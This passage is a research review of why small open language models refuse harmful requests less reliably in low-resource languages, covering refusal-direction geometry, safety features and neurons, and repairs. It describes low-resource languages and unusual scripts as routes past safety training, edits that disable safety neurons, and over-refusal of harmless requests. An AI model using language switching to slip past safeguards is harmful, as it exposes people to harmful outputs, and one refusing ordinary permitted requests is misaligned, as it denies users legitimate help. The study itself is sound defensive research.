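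An invented example shows how refusals can halve while the separation between harmful and harmless requests falls only a little. Suppose a model refuses any request with a harm score above 1.83. In English, scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 0 for harmless requests, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The threshold is 1.17 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the model refuses 87.9% of harmful requests. It also refuses 3.4% of harmless ones.

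For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is:

AUC = Φ( (harmful mean − harmless mean) / √2 )

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Here it is Φ(2.12), or 0.98. Now suppose that in a low-resource language the harmful mean is only 1.68 and nothing else changes:

| Invented case | Harmful mean | Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | AUC |
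|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 1.83 | 87.9% | 3.4% | 0.98 |
| Low-resource language | 1.68 | 1.83 | 44.0% | 3.4% | 0.88 |
| The same, with a lower threshold | 1.68 | 0.84 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.88 |

The average harmful request used to score well above the refusal threshold and now scores just below it. Refusals drop by half, yet a harmful request still scores higher than a harmless one 88% of the time (an AUC of 0.88). AUC measures only how requests rank against one another, so it doesn't reflect that most harmful requests now score below the fixed threshold.

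Still, the AUC has fallen from 0.98 to 0.88, so the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked the wrong way round has risen from about 2% to 12%. The last row shows that a lower threshold restores most refusals of harmful requests but makes the model refuse one harmless request in five. Lowering the threshold by 1.32 would restore the English results exactly only if the harmless scores had fallen by the same 1.32 points as the harmful ones, in which case the AUC would still be 0.98.

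Unlike in the example, the real models refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages (about 10%) than in high-resource ones (about 1%). That rate would have stayed constant if the threshold and the distribution of scores for harmless requests had not changed. Scores for harmless requests may be more spread out in low-resource languages. Some of these refusals may instead be statements that the model didn't understand the language. Faruna found such statements to be common in models of this size.

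### Resetting the threshold

If the signal is usable but shifted, a new threshold should recover many refusals without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a small classifier. They computed a separate direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, which gives every request ten scores instead of one, and trained the classifier to combine the scores. They then calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The method adds the pooled refusal direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes that direction when it labels the request harmless.

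They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that also steer a model differently depending on the request, and the researchers adapted both to the same data. These are averages over three models and six low-resource languages:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
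| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| New classifier | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The new method was the most selective in 17 of the 18 model-language combinations. CAST did no better than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer made them refuse harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones.

Without examples from the target language, the classifier trained on high-resource languages could handle the shift in scores in two models but not in the third. It raised Qwen's selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 and Gemma's from 60.1 to 75.6, and adding 64 target-language examples raised selectivity by only about 4 points more. Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without those examples but rose to 41.5 with them.

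The method barely changed the models' Global-MMLU scores. This is weak evidence that it does no damage, because the scores were already close to chance and had little room to fall.

### Requests that still get an answer

Even after the repair, the models failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues divided these failures into two kinds. Either the classifier had labelled the request harmless, or it had labelled the request harmful and the model answered despite the added direction.

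| Model | Harmful requests still not refused | Share the classifier missed | Share answered despite the added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better threshold could fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but only a third of Qwen's. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful requests correctly, yet the model still failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests after the direction was added. The threshold does not explain these failures, because adding the direction raised the score and the model still did not refuse. The added direction may have been too weak, or refusal in Amharic may also depend on something else. Some of the replies may also have been garbled, since the grader's instructions counted garbled text as a failure to refuse.

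The same pattern appeared on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages that were not simply translated from English. Some of them concern local religious, ethnic and political sensitivities. The repair raised refusals from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. The classifier missed only 2–3% of the requests about local sensitivities, but Qwen still answered 39% of them and Llama 50% after the direction was added. These figures cover harmful requests only.

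The title of the paper by Aziz and colleagues calls safety failures in low-resource languages "action failures, not representation failures". Their conclusion, which is more careful and better supported, is that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

How well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones depends on which harmless requests researchers choose. The harmless requests in PolyRefuse differ from the harmful ones in subject and style, so a model might separate the two groups by those differences alone.

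Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this in Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. First they used obviously harmless instructions, from the same source as PolyRefuse's. Then they used XSTest, whose safe requests resemble its unsafe ones. These are some of the AUC results for Qwen:

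| Language | Obviously harmless requests | Harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Translation barely reduces separation on the obvious requests, as Aziz and colleagues also found. On the look-alikes, separation drops sharply in the three low-resource languages and is close to chance in Amharic. Aya's results are similar. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on the obvious requests and 0.53 on the look-alikes, so the easier test contains clues unrelated to harm.

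Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages, and that resetting a threshold may recover refusals from a weak signal. This is a serious objection to the threshold account, but their two tests differed in more than the harmless requests. The harmful requests came from different collections, and the researchers read activations at layer 13 in the first test and layer 23 in the second, choosing the layer that worked best in English each time. They also ran both models in compressed 4-bit form.

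Translation errors are a bigger concern for harmless requests that look harmful than for ordinary instructions. A question about how to kill a computer process stays harmless only if the translation keeps the technical sense of "kill", and a fairly small model translated the requests. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English. The Telugu and Vietnamese versions came back about equally close to the originals, yet the AUC dropped by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese. However, the check compares strings of characters, so it can miss a single wrong word that reverses whether a request is harmful.

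The loss also correlated with the number of tokens per word. After controlling for this number and for translation quality, resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, though nine languages are too few to separate the effects of these three factors.

### Why two studies of the geometry disagree

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* and the paper by Aziz and colleagues reach nearly opposite conclusions about some of the same cases. Both examined Amharic and Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored well above harmless ones, whereas *The Illusion* found a slightly negative retained component in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama.

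Part of the disagreement arises because the retained component compares the gap between harmful and harmless averages with the same gap in English, while AUC depends on how much the scores overlap. A small positive retained component can therefore occur alongside excellent separation. In the invented example, a retained component of 10% would put the harmful mean at 0.3. The AUC would be only 0.58 if the standard deviation stayed at 1, but 0.98 if the standard deviation also shrank to a tenth.

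A negative retained component puts the AUC below 0.5, at least when the scores are roughly normal. This holds however tightly the scores cluster, because any separation is in the wrong direction. Amharic in Llama had a retained component of −7.4%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.44 in the invented example. The studies must therefore differ in something other than the choice of measure.

*The Illusion* reports results from layer 16 for every model, while Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 for Llama, 15 for Qwen and 20 for Gemma. This difference could matter for Llama, given the variation between layers that Ivanova found. It is unlikely to explain the Qwen results, because the two studies used adjacent layers and still disagreed about both Amharic and Swahili.

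*The Illusion* also computed its direction from English alone, whereas Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages. Pooling should cancel some of what is peculiar to English, and removing the pooled direction did reduce refusals more than removing the English one in Qwen and Gemma. But Balani and Panda's classifier, trained only on English, still separated obviously harmless requests from harmful ones almost perfectly in Amharic and Swahili in the same Qwen model, so a direction from English alone can evidently work. The comparison isn't exact, because their classifier was not a simple difference between averages.

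That leaves the prompts as the most likely cause. PolyRefuse translates the same requests into every language, so any difference in style between the two English collections carries over into Swahili and makes the harm signals look more alike across languages than they are. This design probably overstates how well the harm signal carries over. *The Illusion* probably understates it, because the source of its harmless prompts varies by language.

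The harmful prompts differ too. PolyRefuse's are mostly blunt instructions, while those in *The Illusion* are questions, some of them fairly mild, such as a request for an antidepressant prescription. These would likely produce a weaker signal of harm.

A decisive comparison would change only the harmless prompts. Researchers could keep the native-speaker versions of the harmful questions in *The Illusion* and have the same speakers write a harmless counterpart to each, matched in topic, length and form, in English, Amharic and Swahili. They would then calculate AUC and the retained component on the same activations at every layer, using both the English and the pooled directions. If the AUC in Amharic stayed above 0.85, the models would have a real signal of harm that they fail to use. If it fell to about 0.5, the earlier separation would have come mostly from style.

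An AUC near 0.5 would not show whether the signal is absent or lies along a different direction. A classifier trained in the target language can distinguish these two cases. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained such classifiers on matched pairs in 18 languages. The AUC was at least 0.85 in most of the languages, but performance was close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

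## Safety features, shared neurons and language identity

A classifier can detect harm in a model's activations on a Swahili request, but this does not show whether the parts of the model that represent harm also represent the text's language. If they do, English safety training may strengthen parts that Swahili requests barely activate, and trying to improve safety in Swahili may damage the model's ability to use the language. To find out whether the same parts represent both, researchers have to break activations down into components finer than a single direction.

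### What goes into a sparse autoencoder and what comes out

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Brinkmann and colleagues used to study grammar, takes in one activation (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). Its first half turns them into a much longer list, often with tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the activation *x* from that list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

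Each entry in the list is a feature. It has a fixed direction, *d*, and a number, *f*, for how active it is on this token (*b* is a constant). Training rewards accurate rebuilding but allows only a few dozen active features at a time, so each direction has to be useful on its own. Researchers work out what each feature means after training, from the text that activates it. As a made-up example, a Hindi question about picking a lock might be rebuilt as 3 times a "locks" direction plus 5 times a "Hindi" direction.

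Some features are largely specific to one language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues removed the two features most specific to a language, which made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly worse in others. These features respond to context as well as vocabulary, since a Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly when it followed Spanish text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a model that switched to Chinese while answering in English, and stopped doing so when the researchers suppressed one Chinese-language feature. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), language-specific features appear mostly in the middle and late layers.

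### Safety features in eight languages

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared language features with safety features at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 often indirect questions about harmful or unethical uses of technology, in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful.

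For each language and layer, the researchers ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activity at the end of the prompt reveals about the answer's label. They kept the five best predictors of a harmful answer ("harm features"), the five best predictors of a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. A harm feature predicts whether the model's answer will be harmful, not whether the request is, so it may not match the refusal direction.

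They compared these sets of five in two ways. The first measure is the number of features two sets share, divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two sets with one feature in common score 1/9, or 0.11. The second measure allows for different features that do similar things. They matched each feature in one set to the feature in the other with the most similar direction, then averaged the five cosine similarities. Unrelated directions would score about 0.02.

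| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages in which both safety signals peak in the last third of the layers | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Layers where languages share safety features most | Middle | Late | Middle |
| Similarity of harm and language features, late layers | 0.30 | 0.34 | about 0.1 |
| Highest similarity between English and another language's safety features, late layers | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

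In Llama and Gemma, languages have the most in common in the middle layers, where earlier work also found shared concepts, but the features that best predict whether an answer will be harmful are in later layers. In Qwen, both similarity across languages and harm prediction peak in late layers, where the Arabic and Russian harm features reach a similarity of 0.68.

In those late layers, safety and language identity are mixed in Llama and Qwen but mostly separate in Gemma. The mixing involves similar directions more than shared features. In Qwen, for example, the harm and language features for Hindi score 0.57 on similarity but only 0.09 on overlap, so they are mostly different features that push activations in similar directions.

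English is the most isolated of the eight languages in all three models, which is surprising given how well the English refusal direction works in other languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest that transfer from English may have a weaker basis than people assume. The isolation could also come from the autoencoders. Those for Llama and Qwen were trained mostly on the Pile, a largely English collection, and on chat logs. They may therefore have formed many narrow features for English and a few broad ones shared by several other languages.

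### Why removing a safety feature can change the language

Suppose a harm feature is active at a strength of 6, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction for Hindi. Removing the feature also removes 6 × 0.5 = 3 units of "Hindi" from the activation. At a similarity of 0.04, it removes only 0.24 units. Later layers use the altered activation, so if too little "Hindi" remains, the answer may come out in another language.

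An edit in a late layer is especially likely to have this effect, because the model fixes its output language there. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied activations from a model's good translations into its bad translations of the same sentence. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 could switch the output to English, whichever sentence the activation came from. The content of the sentence carried over only from layer 17 onward, and most switches to languages other than English began at layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in a Qwen and a Llama model.

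Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested the effect on safety by removing the five harm features while the models wrote the first 100 tokens of their answers to Hindi questions:

| Model | Similarity of harm and Hindi features | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fully fluent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
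| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

After the edit, Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma continued to answer in Hindi. This fits the explanation, but the edit had less effect on Gemma overall, including on harm, so the smaller side effects could just reflect a weaker edit. The judges also had instructions to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so some of the apparent safety gain in Llama and Qwen may come from damaged text.

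A swap between Vietnamese and Chinese gives better evidence. At layer 19, the researchers removed the features for harmless Vietnamese answers and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Llama, where the two languages' harm features were almost unrelated (similarity 0.03), the answers stayed in Vietnamese. In Qwen, where they were very similar (0.81), the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the Qwen swap using safety features nearly at right angles to the language features, the answers stayed in Vietnamese. The model, layer and type of edit were the same, so the overlap between safety and language features probably caused the earlier drop in Vietnamese. The repeated swap improved safety less, reducing harmful answers from 19.6% to 17.2%, compared with 15.6% for the original swap.

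The fall in harm is odd, because removing features that predict harmless answers and inserting features that predict harmful ones should, if anything, have made the model less safe. Perhaps losing the Vietnamese harm features outweighed both changes, or perhaps some features predict the answer without helping to cause it.

The similarity scores also predict side effects only roughly. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the same kind of features from Llama on MultiJail requests, English had the lowest similarity and the smallest language shift, as expected, but Chinese shifted slightly more than Vietnamese despite a lower score. A feature can also identify a language reliably without controlling which language the model writes. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, copying a whole activation turned Gemma's output into English in 76–97% of cases, but adding or removing hand-checked language features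 never did.

### Neurons that languages share

Researchers can also look for shared safety mechanisms in neurons, which doesn't require an autoencoder. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, examined English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They looked only at attention and counted each row or column of its weight matrices as a neuron.

To find the safety neurons for a language, the researchers switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the model's output changed on 802 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. In each layer, they listed the 3% of neurons that mattered most for each set, then removed from the harmful list every neuron that was also on the ordinary list. Over 90% of the neurons on the ordinary list were also on the harmful list, so very few remained. The shared safety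 neurons for Bengali are those that remain for both Bengali and English, and they reportedly make up less than 0.3% of all neurons.

Switching off a language's safety neurons greatly weakened refusals. On AdvBench-X, the average unsafe-response rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 67%, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by about one point. Switching off only the shared neurons had a much smaller effect. In languages other than English, the rate rose from 34% to 41% for Llama and from 18% to 28% for Qwen3 8B. This suggests that much of what supports refusal in these languages lies outside the neurons they share with English, although Zhang and colleagues call the second effect a collapse comparable to the first.

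The paper also reports that languages with more safety neurons are safer, which seems inconsistent with its overlap figures. If both lists contain 3% of the neurons, a larger overlap leaves fewer safety neurons. The overlap was 94.7% in English and 91.0% in Bengali, so Bengali should have more safety neurons than English, although it is far less safe.

The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of each model's parameters, on the 802 refusals in English and in translation. These are the average unsafe-response rates on MultiJail requests:

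| What they trained | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| English safety neurons, English examples only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| Random neurons, all languages | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| The whole model, all languages | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% |
| English safety neurons, all languages | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |

Training the English safety neurons worked best in all three models. But in Gemma and Llama, training random neurons produced over 60% of that improvement, so the examples accounted for much of the benefit. Training on English examples alone made Gemma and Qwen less safe on average, even though it targeted the neurons that were supposed to carry safety from English to other languages.

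Some transfer occurred without examples in the target language. When the researchers left Bengali out of Llama's training data, its rate of unsafe responses in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one set of requests and from 73% to 15% on the other. The trained models kept most of their ability on general tests. The paper offers only examples as evidence about refusals of harmless requests, such as a model that still gave a recipe for a "chocolate bomb" dessert. Its results for LoRA, a standard lightweight training method, are identical for Gemma and Llama to two decimal places on both test sets, which looks like a copying error.

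A related study with some of the same researchers did measure refusals of harmless requests. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for safety neurons outside attention in models that process images as well as text. After training these neurons, Qwen3-VL 8B answered 98% of XSTest's safe requests, down from 100%. On harmful requests where the text carried most of the risk, its average unsafe-response rate across ten languages fell from 19.6% to 5.5%. Training random neurons instead lowered the rate to 7.3%. But switching off the safety neurons raised it to 58.4%, while switching off random ones barely changed it. The model's existing refusals evidently depend on particular neurons, but new training can teach refusal through many others.

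### Script and resource tier in Minionese

The studies of features and neurons group languages by how a model processes them. Minionese, the benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues, groups them into four resource tiers. It contains 385 matched pairs of requests, with each request written as a plain translation and in three altered forms. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B responded to all of them.

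Refusal dropped abruptly between the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Llama and Aya each mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and form in the second tier but in only 31% in the third. For Qwen, the share fell from 88% to 50%. Ifebi and colleagues see this drop as a sign of a threshold. The results are consistent with one, but each tier contains only 16 or 20 combinations, and moving a language or two to another tier could change the pattern.

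Qwen failed to refuse 96% of plain Swahili translations, compared with 75% in Yoruba, even though Yoruba is in the lowest tier. All three models also separated harmful from harmless requests less well in Swahili than in the other languages of its tier. But the benchmark checks little more than a reply's language and length before counting it as a success for the attacker, so Llama's 100% compliance with plain Yoruba requests probably includes useless text, as its PolyRefuse result did.

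One altered form of the requests used a script that the language is not normally written in. This made models less safe in some languages and more cautious in others, and the effect on refusal depended more on the language's usual script than on its resource tier. The wording stayed the same, so the total amount of text available in a language can't explain these changes. But text in the unusual script is presumably rare in every language, so a shortage of that text could still explain them.

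### What this adds to the single-direction account

Ifebi and colleagues also tested whether languages share more than one refusal direction. Starting from the English refusal direction, they fitted five orthogonal directions, favouring those that also separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages. Only the first separated them well across languages. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless requests along this direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The other four directions gave gaps that were near zero or slightly reversed. Even the first direction gave almost no gap in the lowest tier or in Swahili.

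Languages can share a single refusal direction even if their safety features differ. The refusal direction is an average over many requests, and small contributions from many features can add up to nearly the same average in English and Hindi even if the five most predictive features are different. The sharing may also end before the output. Kompella and Mahajan found this in Sarvam-30B, a much larger model than the others here. Each layer after the first has 128 "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few process any given token. In the middle of the network, English and five Indian languages had nearly parallel harm directions (cosine similarity 0.90), and each Indian language shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with English. At the last layer, each shared at most two, about as many as expected by chance. Overlap also rose and then fell across the layers of a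 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A model could therefore detect harm similarly in Hindi and English, but produce refusals in Hindi using parts that Hindi shares with few other languages. If English safety training mainly strengthened the parts used for English, refusals in Hindi would benefit less. But the expert result is a correlation, and Kompella and Mahajan offer it only as a candidate explanation for the gap.

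The evidence from features is less secure, partly because it depends on the choice of autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point and found that they shared just 30% of their features in one case. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that vary between training runs still reflect structure that recurs across them. These findings are a reason to trust Upadhyaya and Sikdar's similarity scores more than their counts of shared features.

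Upadhyaya and Sikdar's comparison doesn't settle whether Gemma really differs from Llama and Qwen, because the autoencoders differed too. They trained their own for Llama and Qwen, with about 33,000 and 115,000 features per layer. For Gemma they used public autoencoders of a different type, with about 16,000 features, which Google had trained on the version of the model without instruction tuning. Any of these differences could affect how cleanly safety separates from language. Using the same type and size of autoencoder on all three models would help settle the question.

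Five features per set is also a small sample of whatever a model uses to handle harm, and the labels behind them come from model judges, whose labels matched those of human annotators about 94% of the time. The choice of languages limits the conclusions more, because none of the eight is low-resource. The results therefore don't show how closely safety and language identity are linked in a language like Yoruba, where refusals fail most often.

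## What attempts to close the gap reveal about its cause

Several quite different repairs can make models safer outside English, including adding refusals in the target language, resetting the refusal threshold, and training only the English safety neurons. These repairs can't all be supplying the one thing that was missing. A filter that translated every request into English and blocked the harmful ones would also close the gap, whatever had caused it, so a successful repair is weak evidence about the cause. Comparing a successful repair with a nearly identical one that fails tells us more, because the cause must be related to the difference between them.

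All the repairs described here were tested on small open models, mostly with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

### Copying the English preference for safe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measure how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. For each request, they calculate a reward gap:

reward gap = log P(safe answer) / (its length) − log P(unsafe answer) / (its length)

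P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer, and length is counted in tokens. Without the division, the gap would be biased, because unsafe answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers the total probability. Averaged over 100 requests, the gap in Llama 3.1 8B was far larger in English than in the other languages:

| Language | Reward gap | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
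| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

MPO (multilingual reward gap optimisation) makes the English gap the target for every other language. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = (β · target-language gap − English gap)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model, and β is a scaling constant. With β = 1, an English gap of 1.6 and a Swahili gap of 0.1, the first term is 2.25. It reaches zero when the Swahili gap rises to 1.6. The second term keeps the model's activation on the English request (*h*) close to its original value (*h₀*), to protect the model's abilities in English.

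MPO and DPO used the same training data, 100 English preference pairs and their machine translations into six languages, so the model saw safe and unsafe answers in Swahili under both methods. On MultiJail requests in Swahili, Llama's unsafe-response rate was 38% before training, 37% after DPO and 11% after MPO. A shortage of Swahili examples can't explain why DPO failed on MultiJail, because MPO succeeded with the same examples. On AdvBench-X, though, DPO cut the Swahili rate from 49% to 18%, and MPO cut it to 5%, so the size of MPO's advantage depends on the test.

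The researchers then took the target gap from other languages. These are the unsafe-response rates on MultiJail, with the average covering Chinese and Korean as well:

| Source of the target | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15% | 17% | 50% | 38% | 32% |
| English (standard MPO) | 2% | 2% | 12% | 11% | 6% |
| Arabic | 7% | 4% | 18% | 46% | 17% |
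| Swahili | 21% | 26% | 54% | 82% | 44% |
| Bengali | 36% | 52% | 63% | 84% | 58% |

Arabic nearly halved the average rate, although it made the model less safe in Swahili. Zhao, Hu and colleagues therefore understate its effect when they conclude that none of the three alternatives brought a meaningful improvement. The harm done by Bengali and Swahili follows almost directly from the formula. Their gaps are close to zero, so the training taught the model to be nearly indifferent between safe and unsafe answers.

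English had the largest gap as well as the most training data, so this comparison can't show that English itself matters. Using the average English gap, 1.58, for every request instead of each request's own gap brought only limited gains, so the differences between requests must also carry useful information. In Qwen2.5 7B, which was trained heavily on both Chinese and English, Chinese worked better than English as the source. MPO seems to need a source language, not necessarily English, in which the model already has a strong preference for safe answers that varies with the request.

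Llama also became much safer in English, with its unsafe-response rate falling from 15% to 2%. If MPO had only transferred Llama's existing English safety behaviour to other languages, the English rate should have stayed about the same. At least part of the improvement in Swahili may therefore come from MPO making Llama more likely to refuse in general.

### Making translations look alike inside the model

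*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to 2,835 English preference pairs and adds a second loss that needs translations of the requests but no answers in other languages. For each request, the method takes the last token's final-layer activation in each of ten languages, passes it through a small trainable projection and scales it to length 1. The ten resulting vectors form the columns of a matrix.

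The singular values of that matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the columns spread over different directions. If all ten vectors lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. If they are at right angles to one another, all ten singular values are equal. The consistency loss rewards a dominant σ₁:

consistency loss = −log[ exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + exp(σ₂/τ) + …) ]

The constant τ sets how strict the loss is. For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity *c* ≥ 0, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0 both are 1 and the loss is 0.69. At *c* = 0.8 they are 1.34 and 0.45, and with τ = 0.2 the loss falls to 0.01.

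Training used translated requests in Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, among others, but none in Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai or Vietnamese. These are the unsafe-response rates on MultiJail:

| Model and training | Average, languages used in training | Swahili | Average, languages not used | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 17.3% | 30.8% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| English DPO | 10.5% | 25.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
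| English DPO with consistency loss | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.4% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| English DPO | 2.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| English DPO with consistency loss | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The contrast in Swahili was even greater on the researchers' own test requests. English DPO raised Qwen's share of safe answers from 6% to 7%, while adding the consistency loss raised it to 93% with the same English preference data. As the geometric explanation predicts, English refusals carried over once Swahili requests produced activations like those for English requests. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* finds that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, which also supports this explanation.

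The model's answers suggest a less flattering explanation. Asked in Swahili which country it would bomb, the repaired Qwen replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it. Asked in Bengali about posting anthrax, it again replied in English and failed to recognise the Bengali spelling of "gloves". Both kinds of reply count as safe, although Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the model often defaults to English in low-resource languages and that uncertainty about what a request means leads it to block harmful ones.

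A model's final layer determines its next word, so forcing that layer's activations to match across languages may just make the model begin every answer as it would in English, including with an English apology. The repair would then work by changing the opening words, as the shallow fine-tuning explanation would suggest, without making the model better at recognising harm in Swahili. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that making Llama 8B reply in the user's language could make it less safe, so switching to English may be part of what keeps small models safe.

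Another result is evidence against the idea that the model learned to match meanings. Bu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the translated training requests by cutting them short or inserting unrelated text. The average share of safe answers was 96.6%, compared with 95.9% for clean translations. If the repair depended on linking each Swahili request to its exact English counterpart, this much noise should have lowered the share. Every request in the training data was safety-related, so the model could instead have learned to treat almost any request in these languages as it treats a harmful one in English. The researchers did not test whether the model refused harmless requests, which would have revealed this.

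The results are also harder to interpret because graders treat garbled text differently. When Bu and colleagues trained Qwen with MPO for comparison, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the MultiJail requests in Swahili, yet only 4.4% of its Swahili answers on their other test counted as safe. The MultiJail grader had a separate label for irrelevant or unnatural replies, while the other grader had only a scale from 0 to 10. Many of the Swahili answers were probably neither harmful nor sensible.

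### Reading harm from the middle layers

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety data in only English, Chinese and Korean, with no requests translated into other languages. They first looked for the layer where activations group most by meaning and least by language. For each layer, they calculated one silhouette score with requests grouped by meaning, so that translations of the same request were together, and another with requests grouped by language. They chose the layer where the first score exceeded the second by the most.

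A small classifier, with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, learned to detect harmful requests from that layer. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to answer with the classifier's output as an additional input. They adapted the fine-tuning from KTO, a form of preference tuning that uses answers labelled good or bad individually, so ordinary KTO is the closest comparison:

| Unsafe-response rate | Original | KTO | LASA |
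|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili, MultiJail | 56% | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili, HarmBench | 86% | 73% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali, MultiJail | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili, MultiJail | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali, HarmBench | 65% | 15% | 17% |

This result is the clearest evidence from any of the repairs that Qwen had a usable harm signal in Swahili and that ordinary safety training failed to use it. The classifier was trained without Swahili, so it must have relied on something that Swahili requests share with English, Chinese or Korean ones. But the result doesn't prove that a missing connection between this signal and refusal caused the original gap, because LASA adds a harm detector that the model didn't have before, and a good enough detector would help whatever the cause. In Llama, ordinary KTO already removed most of the harmful answers, so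 the connection was evidently not missing altogether.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The original Qwen model responded unsafely to 56% of Swahili MultiJail requests here but to 31% in the tests by Bu and colleagues, although both evaluations used GPT-4o as the grader.

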